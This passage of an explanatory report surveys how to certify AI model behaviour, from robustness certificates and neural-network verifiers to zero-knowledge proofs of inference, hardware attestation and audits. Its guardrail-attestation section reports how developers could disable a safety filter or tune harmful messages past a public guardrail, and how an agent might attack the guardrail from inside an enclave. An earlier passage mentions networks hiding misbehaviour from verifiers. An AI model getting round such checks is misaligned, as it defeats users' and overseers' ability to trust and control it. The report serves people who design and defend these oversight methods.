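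Large radii require very many copies. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote supports a radius of about 0.75 with 100 copies and only about 1.9 with 100,000.

Soundness here means at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius, assuming the hospital runs the procedure once. If the hospital repeated it with fresh noise and published only the largest radius, it would produce false certificates more often. An outside checker should therefore draw the noise itself or make sure that the hospital could not choose it.

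### Accuracy and cost since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of their test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card. No other certified method worked on ImageNet at the time.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares newer methods on a faster processor. The percentages below are certified accuracy, the share of test images that a method classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

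| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| Betting CS | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 |
| UCAN | 58.9% | 50.1% | 121.6 |
| LBS | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

Standard smoothing scores below the 2019 figure at radius 0.5, partly because Lin and colleagues used one noise level for every radius, while Cohen and colleagues chose the best one for each. Betting CS uses better statistics to reach the same accuracy in a fifth of the time. UCAN, which uses asymmetric noise, raises accuracy but is hardly any faster.

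LBS, Lin and colleagues' own method, gains speed by giving up some soundness. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function and draws samples from a formula based on that approximation, instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. The confidence bound therefore applies to the approximation. Lin and colleagues bound part of the approximation error under certain assumptions, but they don't subtract any error from the radius. A hospital could use LBS to estimate how robust its network is, but a validator that must never accept a false radius would need a stronger guarantee.

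The theorem holds for any network, but the radius can be too small to be useful if the network was not trained on noisy images. When Lin and colleagues applied standard smoothing to an ordinarily trained network, it certified only 0.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a second network before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes such a setup, with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a gain of two percentage points over earlier work at radius 0, where the certificate allows no change to the image, but the gain shrank at larger radii.

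Computing time matters most on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, Lin and colleagues needed 690.9 seconds to certify one thumbnail-sized picture by standard smoothing, which is too long for a camera in a moving car.

### Networks with a built-in limit

A network can also have a limit on how fast its scores change. It is called L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the scores by more than L × d. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. For example, if L = 1 and the network gives "tumour" a score of 3.1 and "no tumour" a score of 1.7, the radius is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

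Almost every ordinary network has some L, but a useful one is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid L that is usually far too large, so the certified radius is tiny. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building the network from layers that each have a limit of 1 and training it to keep the scores well apart.

For years such networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1. Its layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly. To save time, LipNeXt approximates the training updates, which makes the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, and it corrects the drift after each pass through the data. Anyone who relies on the certificate should measure the finished matrices,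 because the value of L is part of the trusted base.

### Verifiers that check every case

Other programs, called verifiers, take an existing network and try to prove a claim about all inputs in a range. Suppose the lender from the first section wants to prove that its model approves the loan for every income from 2,900 to 3,100. Let t be the difference from 3,000 in hundreds, so that t runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the model is a tiny network:

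u = max(0, 2 + t)

v = max(0, 1 + t)

score = u − v − 0.5

It approves when the score is above zero. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks.

Bound propagation works through the network one layer at a time and keeps the lowest and highest values that each quantity can take. Here u lies between 1 and 3, and v between 0 and 2, so the score lies between 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. These bounds are correct but don't settle the claim, because the lower one combines the value of u at an income of 2,900 with the value of v at 3,100, and no applicant has both incomes.

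Constraint solving takes into account that u and v depend on the same t. Across this range neither 2 + t nor 1 + t is negative, so u = 2 + t and v = 1 + t, which gives u − v = 1. The model refuses only if u − v is at most 0.5, so it approves every income in the range.

The work grows when a ReLU can switch off within the range. If the lender extends the range down to 2,880, the solver must check two cases. Above 2,900, the argument is the same as before. Below 2,900, v is 0 and the score is 1.5 + t, which is at least 0.3. Each ReLU that might switch can double the number of cases. The general verification problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids enormous running times on the hardest networks. Fast verifiers use looser bounds and sometimes return "unknown" for a true claim.

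If the lender extends the range to 2,840, the solver finds a counterexample. At that income t is −1.6, u is 0.4, v is 0 and the score is −0.1, so the model refuses. Anyone with the model can confirm this by running it. The refusal is correct under the lender's rule, because 1,000 is more than 35% of 2,840, so a certificate that included this income would have proved the model wrong.

Verifiers can check claims other than robustness. Their oldest standard test is a network that uses five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One claim to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

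### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier is a large program written for speed, and an error in it could make it approve a false claim. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a smaller program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou, a constraint-based verifier, does this. When Marabou finds no counterexample, its proof includes multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction, much as the workshop's multipliers combined its limits into a bound. In the loan model, the multipliers are 1 for the equation for u and −1 for the equation for v. The negative multiplier is safe because these are equations, not inequalities.

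Checking a combination like this is easy, but a network with many ReLUs may need one for each of a huge number of cases. Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so rounding errors could affect its verdict. Other researchers wrote an exact-arithmetic checker in Imandra, a language designed for formal proof. Cordeiro and colleagues report that it is slower, so users must choose between speed and a checker without rounding errors.

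Even an exact check proves a claim about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A score that is provably above zero in real arithmetic can therefore be below zero when computed on a graphics card.

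Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found such counterexamples to certified networks. They also cite researchers who built networks whose hidden misbehaviour a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Verifying the exact floating-point computation would solve this, but the standard file format for networks does not specify the order of operations. Some systems choose the order while the network runs, and tools that analyse the actual code scale poorly to networks of useful size. Converting a network to whole-number arithmetic removes some of these problems but requires different verification methods.

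### A fairness certificate for each applicant

Verifiers like Marabou read the network's parameters, which the lender wants to keep secret. If the lender runs the verifier itself and announces the result, the applicant has to trust that the lender used the same model that evaluated her application.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines a certificate about the model's behaviour with a zero-knowledge proof. It certifies individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. For each applicant, the certificate gives a radius within which the decision stays the same, whatever values the sensitive attributes take. If the only sensitive attribute is sex, recorded as one of two values, the method finds a robustness radius for the applicant's details with each value and uses the smaller. If changing the recorded sex alone changes the decision, the radius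 is zero.

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear within each one. The method uses this structure to find the radius, starting in the applicant's region and working outwards until it reaches a place where the decision could change.

The lender commits to its parameters before any applications arrive. It then sends each applicant the decision, the radius and a proof that it computed the radius correctly from the committed parameters. The applicant learns how far to rely on the decision without seeing the model. The lender must produce a new proof for every application. The method covers only fully connected networks, a simple type better suited to tables of data than to images.

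The certificate depends on the choice of sensitive attributes and on the definition of similarity. If postcode predicts ethnicity well but isn't on the list of sensitive attributes, the certificate covers only small changes in how the model encodes postcode. The certificate also covers only one applicant at a time, so checking whether the model treats whole groups differently requires a separate audit.

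### Certificates for controllers

A controller makes a long series of decisions, and small errors in each could add up until a robot drives down a staircase. The falling whole numbers used to certify the warehouse robot have a continuous counterpart, the Lyapunov function, which engineers have used for more than a century. This function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. To prove that the system reaches the goal, engineers must show that the function keeps falling as the system moves.

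Suppose a robot is x metres from its charging station, and its controller always sets its velocity to −x, so that it slows down as it gets closer. The function V = x² is zero at the station and positive elsewhere. V changes at a rate of 2x times the velocity, or −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the station. This proves, without simulating the robot's path, that the robot gets arbitrarily close to the station.

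A barrier function proves that the system never enters a dangerous region. Suppose a staircase is 10 metres from the station, and the robot always starts within 5 metres of the station. Let h = x − 8, which is negative where the robot starts and positive at the staircase. To reach the staircase, the robot would have to cross the line at 8 metres, where the controller drives it back at 8 metres per second.

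Finding such functions by hand is hard for complicated machines. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that, like Zikelic's, learn the controller and the certificate together. The conditions on the certificate also guide training, because any state that violates them shows what to correct. Researchers have used these methods for walking robots, drones flying through turbulence and systems of more than 1,000 agents.

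A network trained on sampled states may still violate the conditions at other states, so Zikelic's verifier sends counterexamples back for more training. This learner–verifier loop ends once the verifier proves that no state in the stated region violates the conditions. The loop may never produce this proof, because the learner may keep producing certificates that fail at new states or the verifier may run out of time. Giacobbe points out that this kind of training is entirely unsupervised, so nobody has to supply examples of correct certificates.

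A barrier function can also screen individual actions. Before the robot acts, a small program checks whether the proposed action satisfies the barrier condition and, if it doesn't, substitutes the nearest action that does. This works regardless of what proposed the action. The robot may get stuck, though, if every safe action takes it away from its goal.

All of these proofs rely on equations for how the machine moves. If the robot slides on a wet floor and the equations don't account for sliding, it can violate a property that the certificate correctly proves for the equations.

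### Stable answers can be wrong

A robustness certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong about all nearby images.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about correctness, but only on average. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital has 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that it didn't use for training. It scores how badly the model's output fits each known diagnosis, sorts the scores from best to worst and takes the 90th as a cutoff. For a new X-ray, it returns every diagnosis whose score is no worse than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, so that any ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely, the set contains the right diagnosis with probability at least 90%. But if there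 are four easy cases for each hard one, the method could cover 98% of easy cases and only 58% of hard ones and still reach 90% overall. A validator can check that the hospital followed the procedure, but not whether the set for this patient contains the right diagnosis.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. Researchers often describe the certified radius as a limit on how close the nearest adversarial example can be, which assumes that the input is clean. In use, nobody knows whether it is, because an attacker may have altered the image before the model saw it. The altered image can then carry a valid certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify that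 class for every image at a radius of about 0.34, so if the class were "no tumour", the smoothed classifier would miss every tumour and still have a certificate for each answer.

The certificate still rules out small attacks that change the answer. Suppose the hospital receives an image with a certified radius of 0.64. If an attacker moved the original by less than 0.64, the original lies inside the certified region, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. An attack that changed the answer must therefore have moved the image by at least 0.64. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant if the attacker's changes are known to be within the certified limit. The dispute is over whether anyone knows this in practice.

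For images, a radius of 0.64 is small. Few people would notice if every one of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph changed by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Yet that change gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52, well outside the certified region. Rotating a photograph slightly can also produce a large ℓ2 distance. A certificate that measures changes in one way may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who makes a different kind of change.

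Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction conflicts with the purpose of a certificate that any third party can check. A hospital might reduce the conflict by publishing only whether the radius exceeds a fixed minimum, though an attacker could still learn something from that.

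Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is better than none, and that this is still research for specialists who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, and that managers without technical training will eventually make decisions based on these certificates. They call the likely result security theatre. This is a strong objection to how people advertise certificates, but it doesn't show that the theorems are wrong.

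The certificates are easier to defend when the possible change has a known limit and nobody chooses it maliciously. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest 50, the true income is within 25 of the recorded one. A certificate covering incomes from 2,900 to 3,100 then proves that rounding an income to 3,000 did not decide the loan.

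## Proving that a committed model produced the output

A loan applicant may have a certificate that the lender's model is stable under small changes to her income and still not know whether that model judged her application. Users of hosted language models have the same problem. The provider could run a smaller model than the one it advertises, round the parameters more coarsely to save money, or cut the answer short, and the text might look much the same.

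A proof of inference shows that each answer was computed with the parameters, usually called weights, that the company committed to before anyone used the model. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without seeing the weights.

The claim doesn't depend on what makes an answer good, so it suits X-rays, loans and essays equally well. Earlier test results also stay relevant, because the lender can't secretly switch models after the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other uses Anthropic suggests, such as letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets.

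Solberg (2026) writes the claim in *Sable* as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the input, y is the output, W is the committed weights, and r is the seed that controls the randomness in a language model's text. The company must not choose the seed, because it could then generate a hundred answers, return the one it liked best, and still have a valid proof that the model produced it.

### One small layer, step by step

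Suppose a layer in the lender's network takes two inputs, 5 and 3, and computes two sums:

0.75 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.25

0.25 × 5 − 1 × 3 = −1.75

It rounds both down, to 2 and −2, and applies a ReLU, which leaves 2 unchanged and turns −2 into 0. The layer's output is therefore (2, 0).

To avoid fractions, the lender multiplies the weights by 4, which gives 3, −2, 1 and −4, and commits to these four numbers. It then describes the layer as a set of equations, called constraints, over a finite field. A finite field of this kind is a number system in which results wrap around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. With the prime 97, for example, 98 is the same as 1, and −2 is the same as 95. Field arithmetic is exact, so the lender and the validator always agree on whether an equation holds. The two sums become:

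3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9

1 × 5 − 4 × 3 = −7

The layer must now divide by 4 and round down. The lender supplies each quotient and remainder, and the constraints require every remainder to be 0, 1, 2 or 3:

9 = 4 × 2 + 1

−7 = 4 × (−2) + 1

A ReLU is awkward to express using only addition and multiplication, so proof systems use a lookup table. Here the table could list every whole number from −12 to 11 with its ReLU value, and the lender proves that the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, 0) appear in it.

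The table also stops the lender from exploiting the wrap-around. In this field, 4 × 75 = 300 is the same as 9, so without the table the lender could claim that 9 divided by 4 is 75. This kind of fraud is harder to prevent in large networks. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a transformer can reach about 500 million, so every constraint needs bounds that keep both sides from wrapping around.

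The validator could check all these equations itself, but it would need the weights and would have to repeat the whole computation. Instead, the lender commits to the intermediate numbers as well, and the validator tests random combinations of them. Say its first random number is 10. Adding ten times the second sum to the first gives:

13 × 5 − 42 × 3 = −61

If the lender had lied about either sum, this equation would hold for at most one of the 97 possible random numbers.

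Most provers for large models then use the sumcheck protocol. The lender draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 13 − 55t equals 13 at t = 0 and −42 at t = 1, and the line 5 − 2t equals 5 and 3. The lender multiplies the two lines together and sends the result:

g(t) = 65 − 301t + 110t²

The validator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 65 − 126 = −61. It then picks another random number, say t = 3, and computes g(3) = 152. The lender must then show that its two lines multiply to 152 at t = 3. They do, because they equal −152 and −1 there.

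Both values are weighted sums of numbers that the lender has already committed to. For the weights, the sum is:

−2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) − 20 × 1 + 30 × (−4) = −152

The commitment schemes in these systems let the lender prove such a sum without opening the individual weights.

To lie about the total of −61, the lender would have had to send a different g. Two different curves of this kind agree in at most two places, so at least 95 of the 97 choices of t would expose the lie. Real systems choose t from far more numbers, and Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³.

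The protocol saves no work on a sum of two terms, but it takes only 30 rounds for a sum of about a billion. To avoid a back-andforth exchange, the lender computes the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, which prevents it from simply picking convenient ones.

The value −152 reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system masks such values with random numbers, but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

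### Splitting the proof by layers

Proving a whole network at once takes an enormous amount of memory, so *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs. Without the links, a prover could cheat by giving valid proofs for layer 3 on one set of numbers and layer 4 on another, even though the two did not come from the same run.

To prevent this, the company commits to the numbers that pass between each pair of layers. The proof for layer 3 shows that its output opens a commitment, B₃, and the proof for layer 4 shows that its input opens the same B₃. The commitment is binding, so layer 3's output must match layer 4's input. It is also hiding, so the user learns nothing about the numbers.

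The company then hashes the commitments into a chain. Each link is the hash of the previous link, the next commitment and the layer's number, so the last link fixes every commitment and its position.

The validator makes four checks:

- The commitment to the weights is the one the company announced.
- Every link in the chain is the correct hash.
- Every layer's proof is valid for the committed weights and the commitments on either side of that layer.
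- The first proof starts from the user's input, and the last commitment opens to the answer the user received.

The validator can skip some layers to save time, but it would then miss any tampering in those layers.

Besides the ReLU, transformers use smooth functions such as exponentials. NanoZK stores 1,024 or 2,048 points of each function in a table and approximates the function with straight lines between them. In Wang's tests on several small models, this approximation changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by less than 0.01%.

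The proofs for a 12-layer network total about 83 kB, and separate processors can produce them in parallel. The evidence on speed is much weaker, because Wang measured a complete transformer block only up to a width of 128 numbers per token (a token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes). The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768.

For width 768, Wang projects 25 seconds on a graphics card for the attention part of one block, which relates tokens to each other, but this looks too low. Attention took 184 seconds at width 256 on an ordinary processor, and by Wang's rule the time grows with the square of the width, which gives about 1,660 seconds at width 768. Even the largest speedup Wang assumes, a factor of 30, would reduce that only to about 55 seconds. In Wang's tests, a graphics card performed the central operation at most about twice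 as fast as 32 processor threads.

### What a proof costs

*DiFR* (2025) cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token to prove the output of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeated an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every new token. Newer systems instead prove a single pass over the finished reply, which a model can process all at once even though it writes one token at a time.

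The table's figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which collected the costs that developers report. The figures for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Checking | Published as |
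|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics card | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Not listed | Conference paper |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Processor only | 174 tokens a minute | Not listed | 1–3.7 s | Preprint |
| NanoZK | One block, width 128 | Processor only | 94 s | 5.7 kB | About 1.8 s | Conference paper |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | Company preprint, public code |
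| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 graphics card | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Company prototype, public code |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics card | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Not listed | Vendor claim, no public code |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a checking time of 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Attestable labels its own results as alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. noze also cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one processor core. The preprint describes no experimental setup, so it is unclear how to compare this figure with the others.

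Even the better-documented figures are hard to compare. Part of the proving time is fixed, so longer texts give higher rates. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve on GPT-2 and found that increasing the text from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. Proving 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds with 32 processor threads, or about 9 tokens a minute, compared with 174 in the table.

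The systems also prove different things. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg, who built a competing system, says that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one output token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test. Neither setting checks random sampling or detects when the company has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers every token, the point where the reply ends, and any random choices made from the agreed seed. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights.

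Both systems prove the outputs of a whole-number version of the model, not the floating-point version that companies normally run. Floating-point results can change depending even on which other requests the card is processing, and one changed token can change everything after it. The company therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers too, because some of the floating-point version's answers would differ from the ones it can prove.

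For Qwen2.5, Solberg found that the whole-number version and the original had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, and that the whole-number version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. But a different next word is often just as good, and for two newer Qwen models the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A regulator who approved the original model would still need to test the version that the company commits to.

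Proving still takes far longer than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it certifies, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public prices. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-card time as a standard serving program. It also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and each commitment covers about 16 million requests. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

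FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow validator in Lean that accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

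### Certifying a benchmark score

A proof of inference identifies the weights that produced an output, but a user may not know how well those weights perform. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) addressed both questions early on in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* by proving a benchmark score for a committed model.

Suppose the lender has 5,000 old applications with known outcomes. It runs its model on each one and produces a proof of inference that contains the application, the model's decision and a hash of the weights. Anyone can check the 5,000 proofs, confirm that they all contain the same hash, and count the correct decisions. When a new applicant later receives a decision, she can demand a proof for her case. If its hash matches, the lender used the same model for her decision as for the old applications. The model's accuracy on new applications may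 still differ from its accuracy on the old ones.

South and colleagues consider several ways to package the proofs. Publishing them all lets outsiders examine properties that the benchmark didn't measure. For example, a face-recognition system may have high accuracy overall but much lower accuracy for some groups, which outsiders could discover only from the individual results. But a competitor could train a copycat model on the published outputs. An alternative is to publish one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and yield the stated score. This keeps the outputs private but prevents outsiders from examining the individual results.

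They also separate answering from proving, a strategy they call "predict, then prove". The lender gives its decision immediately and saves the data needed for a proof. It can produce the proof minutes later, or only when somebody challenges the decision. Each challenge checks only one decision, but random challenges would make it risky for the lender to routinely substitute another model.

The challenge as they describe it has a weakness. The proof uses rounded numbers, so the proven output only has to match the original within stated accuracy bounds. For an application close to the lender's cutoff, those bounds could include both approval and refusal. Serving the whole-number model from the start, as Solberg proposes, would remove the ambiguity.

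South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a language model and networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one of the digit networks, the certificate for the whole test set was under 100 MB.

### Hardware attestation

A company can use hardware attestation instead of proving the computation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a protected area of the machine, called an enclave, loads a program whose hash is called the measurement. The program processes the input x, produces the response r, and requests a signed document from the platform that contains the measurement and a hash of x and r together.

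The user checks that the signature traces back to the platform's published key, that the measurement matches the hash she computes from the program's public code, and that the other hash matches the input she sent and the response she received. To certify which model answered, the measured program would also have to hash the weights it loads and compare the result with the company's commitment.

The company users must trust depends on the platform. Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so their users must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. On Intel's equivalent, they would have to trust Intel. The measured program must also be correct, because the signature doesn't show that the code works as described.

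Besides its lower cost, attestation has the advantage of privacy. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an enclave can conceal the input, the program and the output. A company could therefore process a prompt without its staff being able to read it. NanoZK hides the weights from the user, but the company still sees the prompt.

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, running inside the enclave increased response times by 25 to 38%. Producing the signed document took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent.

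These figures come from an ordinary processor and exclude the language models, which ran elsewhere. They don't measure the overhead of attesting a large model on a graphics card, which is the overhead to compare with the 41 to 94 times that Sable and FlashProve need.

### Attesting that a safety filter ran

Jin and colleagues used their enclave to certify a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's messages or actions for harmful content. A developer may advertise a well-known guardrail and then switch it off to save money or avoid refusals. Users can't inspect the agent to find out, because the developer keeps its instructions secret.

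In this system, the measured program contains the public guardrail and a wrapper that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave measures this program before loading the secret agent, so the signed document identifies the guardrail without revealing the agent.

The system's checks caught every change in tests that altered a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) or the response (100 trials). This shows that the implementation compares hashes and signatures properly, but the trials did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

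The measured program also relied on services outside the enclave. It called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the agent's answers and used another company's interface to call Llama Guard 3, which classified messages as safe or unsafe. The attestation covers the code that made these calls, but it doesn't show which weights the other companies ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services. A proof of inference from each service could show which weights it ran.

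They warn that their certificate "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, so the other 46% could still carry a valid attestation.

Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can experiment with it in private until harmful messages get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that offers misleading financial advice with a valid certificate. If the developer can load code that runs commands inside the enclave, the agent might also attack the guardrail from within. They suggest allowing the developer to add only text instructions after the measurement.

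The certificate stops a developer from claiming to use a guardrail that never ran. One recommendation is that users accept it only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. Most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, so somebody else has to maintain a list of the ones that qualify.

### Choosing between proof and attestation

Proof and attestation can support nearly the same claim, that a known program produced a given output from a given input. The choice between them depends largely on what each would cost at production scale and how often its assumptions fail, and nobody has established either.

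To settle the first, an independent group would have to run the same model on the same graphics cards under normal load, once with attestation and once with proofs, and publish the full costs. The existing results are prototypes, company figures and projections. At Sable's ratio, a company that keeps 1,000 cards busy answering questions would need more than 40,000 others to prove every answer. Attestation could not plausibly cost nearly that much, so proofs would have to become much cheaper before a busy chat service could use them for every answer.

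The cost matters less when decisions are few and valuable. Several proofs at 6.4 cents each would add little to the cost of a mortgage, and an applicant can wait a few minutes for them. The lender would probably care more about whether it had to reveal its weights and whether the whole-number model was as accurate as the original.

The second fact requires a public record of every serious flaw, including how long it went unnoticed and what an attacker could have done with it. A simple count would not be enough, because researchers have found flaws in both proof systems and enclaves. Someone who extracts an enclave's signing key can sign any number of false statements, and nobody can tell from the signatures alone which statements are genuine. By contrast, users can fix a bug found in a validator's code and run the corrected validator on their stored proofs.

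Proofs can also all become unreliable at once if someone solves the mathematical problem their security depends on. A large quantum computer could solve the problem behind NanoZK, which is a real concern for proofs about a 30-year mortgage. Sable and FlashProve instead rely on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to remain secure against such computers.

A lender could use both methods, attesting every decision and proving the ones that applicants challenge. An applicant's demand for proof would then expose anyone who had forged an attestation to hide a cheaper model.

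## Committing to a run and auditing it later

At Sable's ratio, a company does more than 40 times as much work to prove an answer as to produce it, and most users will never question the answer. The company could instead commit to each run, which can take only milliseconds, and let auditors check a few runs afterwards. It can't change a run after committing to it, and it doesn't know which runs the auditors will pick, so it risks being caught every time it cheats.

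*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes such a scheme for hosted language models. The provider publishes a hash of its model. While answering, it records the scores behind each choice, such as which token comes next, and sends the user a commitment to those scores along with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and identifies itself only after receiving both, so a provider that wanted to run the proper model only for auditors would have to recognise them from their prompts. Even for the largest open models, the provider has to store only about 1 KB per token.

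### Opening a random path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues audit a single run by checking a tiny part of it. Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, and the full list of activations from a run is the trace. The method has four steps:

- After training, an honest party publishes a Merkle commitment to the weights.
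- For each query, the provider returns the answer and a Merkle commitment to the whole trace.
- The validator sends random numbers that select a path through the network, from one output neuron back to the input, one layer at a time.
- The provider opens the weights and activations that feed each neuron on the path, and the validator recomputes those neurons.

Suppose the lender's network takes an applicant's income and repayment in thousands, 3 and 1, and computes:

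a = max(0, 2 × 3 − 3 × 1) = 3

b = max(0, 1 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 2

score = a − b = 1

Suppose a lender's model computes a = 3 and b = 2, and approves a loan if the score, a − b, is above zero. The lender wants to refuse the loan, so it claims a score of −1. The validator first checks that the committed values of a and b give the claimed score. If the lender commits to the true values, this check fails, because 3 − 2 is not −1. The lender therefore commits to a = 1 and b = 2, and the check passes. The validator then picks a or b at random and recomputes it. If it picks a, it gets 3 instead of 1 and rejects the score. If it picks b, it gets 2, as committed, and accepts the false score.

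Checking scattered neurons would work less well than following a path. Anchuri and colleagues found that different models often have similar activations in their early layers and differ only in later ones. A path always passes through the later layers, and it ends at the input, which the user already knows.

Still, a provider that alters one neuron in a layer of N neurons can escape detection on a single path with probability at least 1 − 1/N. Llama-2-7B, the language model tested, has layers at least 4,096 neurons wide, so one path would catch such a change with probability at most 1/4,096. The validator would need more than 12,000 paths to catch it with 95% probability.

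Anchuri and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee, which they call other-model soundness. It applies to a provider that runs a different model and commits to the trace that model actually produced. The guarantee requires two conditions. First, when two models give clearly different outputs, their traces must also differ by some minimum amount, except with probability ε₁. Second, the path test must accept a trace that differs this much with probability at most ε₂. If both hold, the provider escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

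No theorem shows that trained networks meet the first condition, so the evidence is experimental. One experiment compared a network that distinguishes dogs from cats with one that distinguishes dogs from squirrels, using 3,522 photographs of dogs and 50 random paths for each photograph. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070, whereas an honest run should give a difference close to zero. A second experiment compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 short texts. The average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

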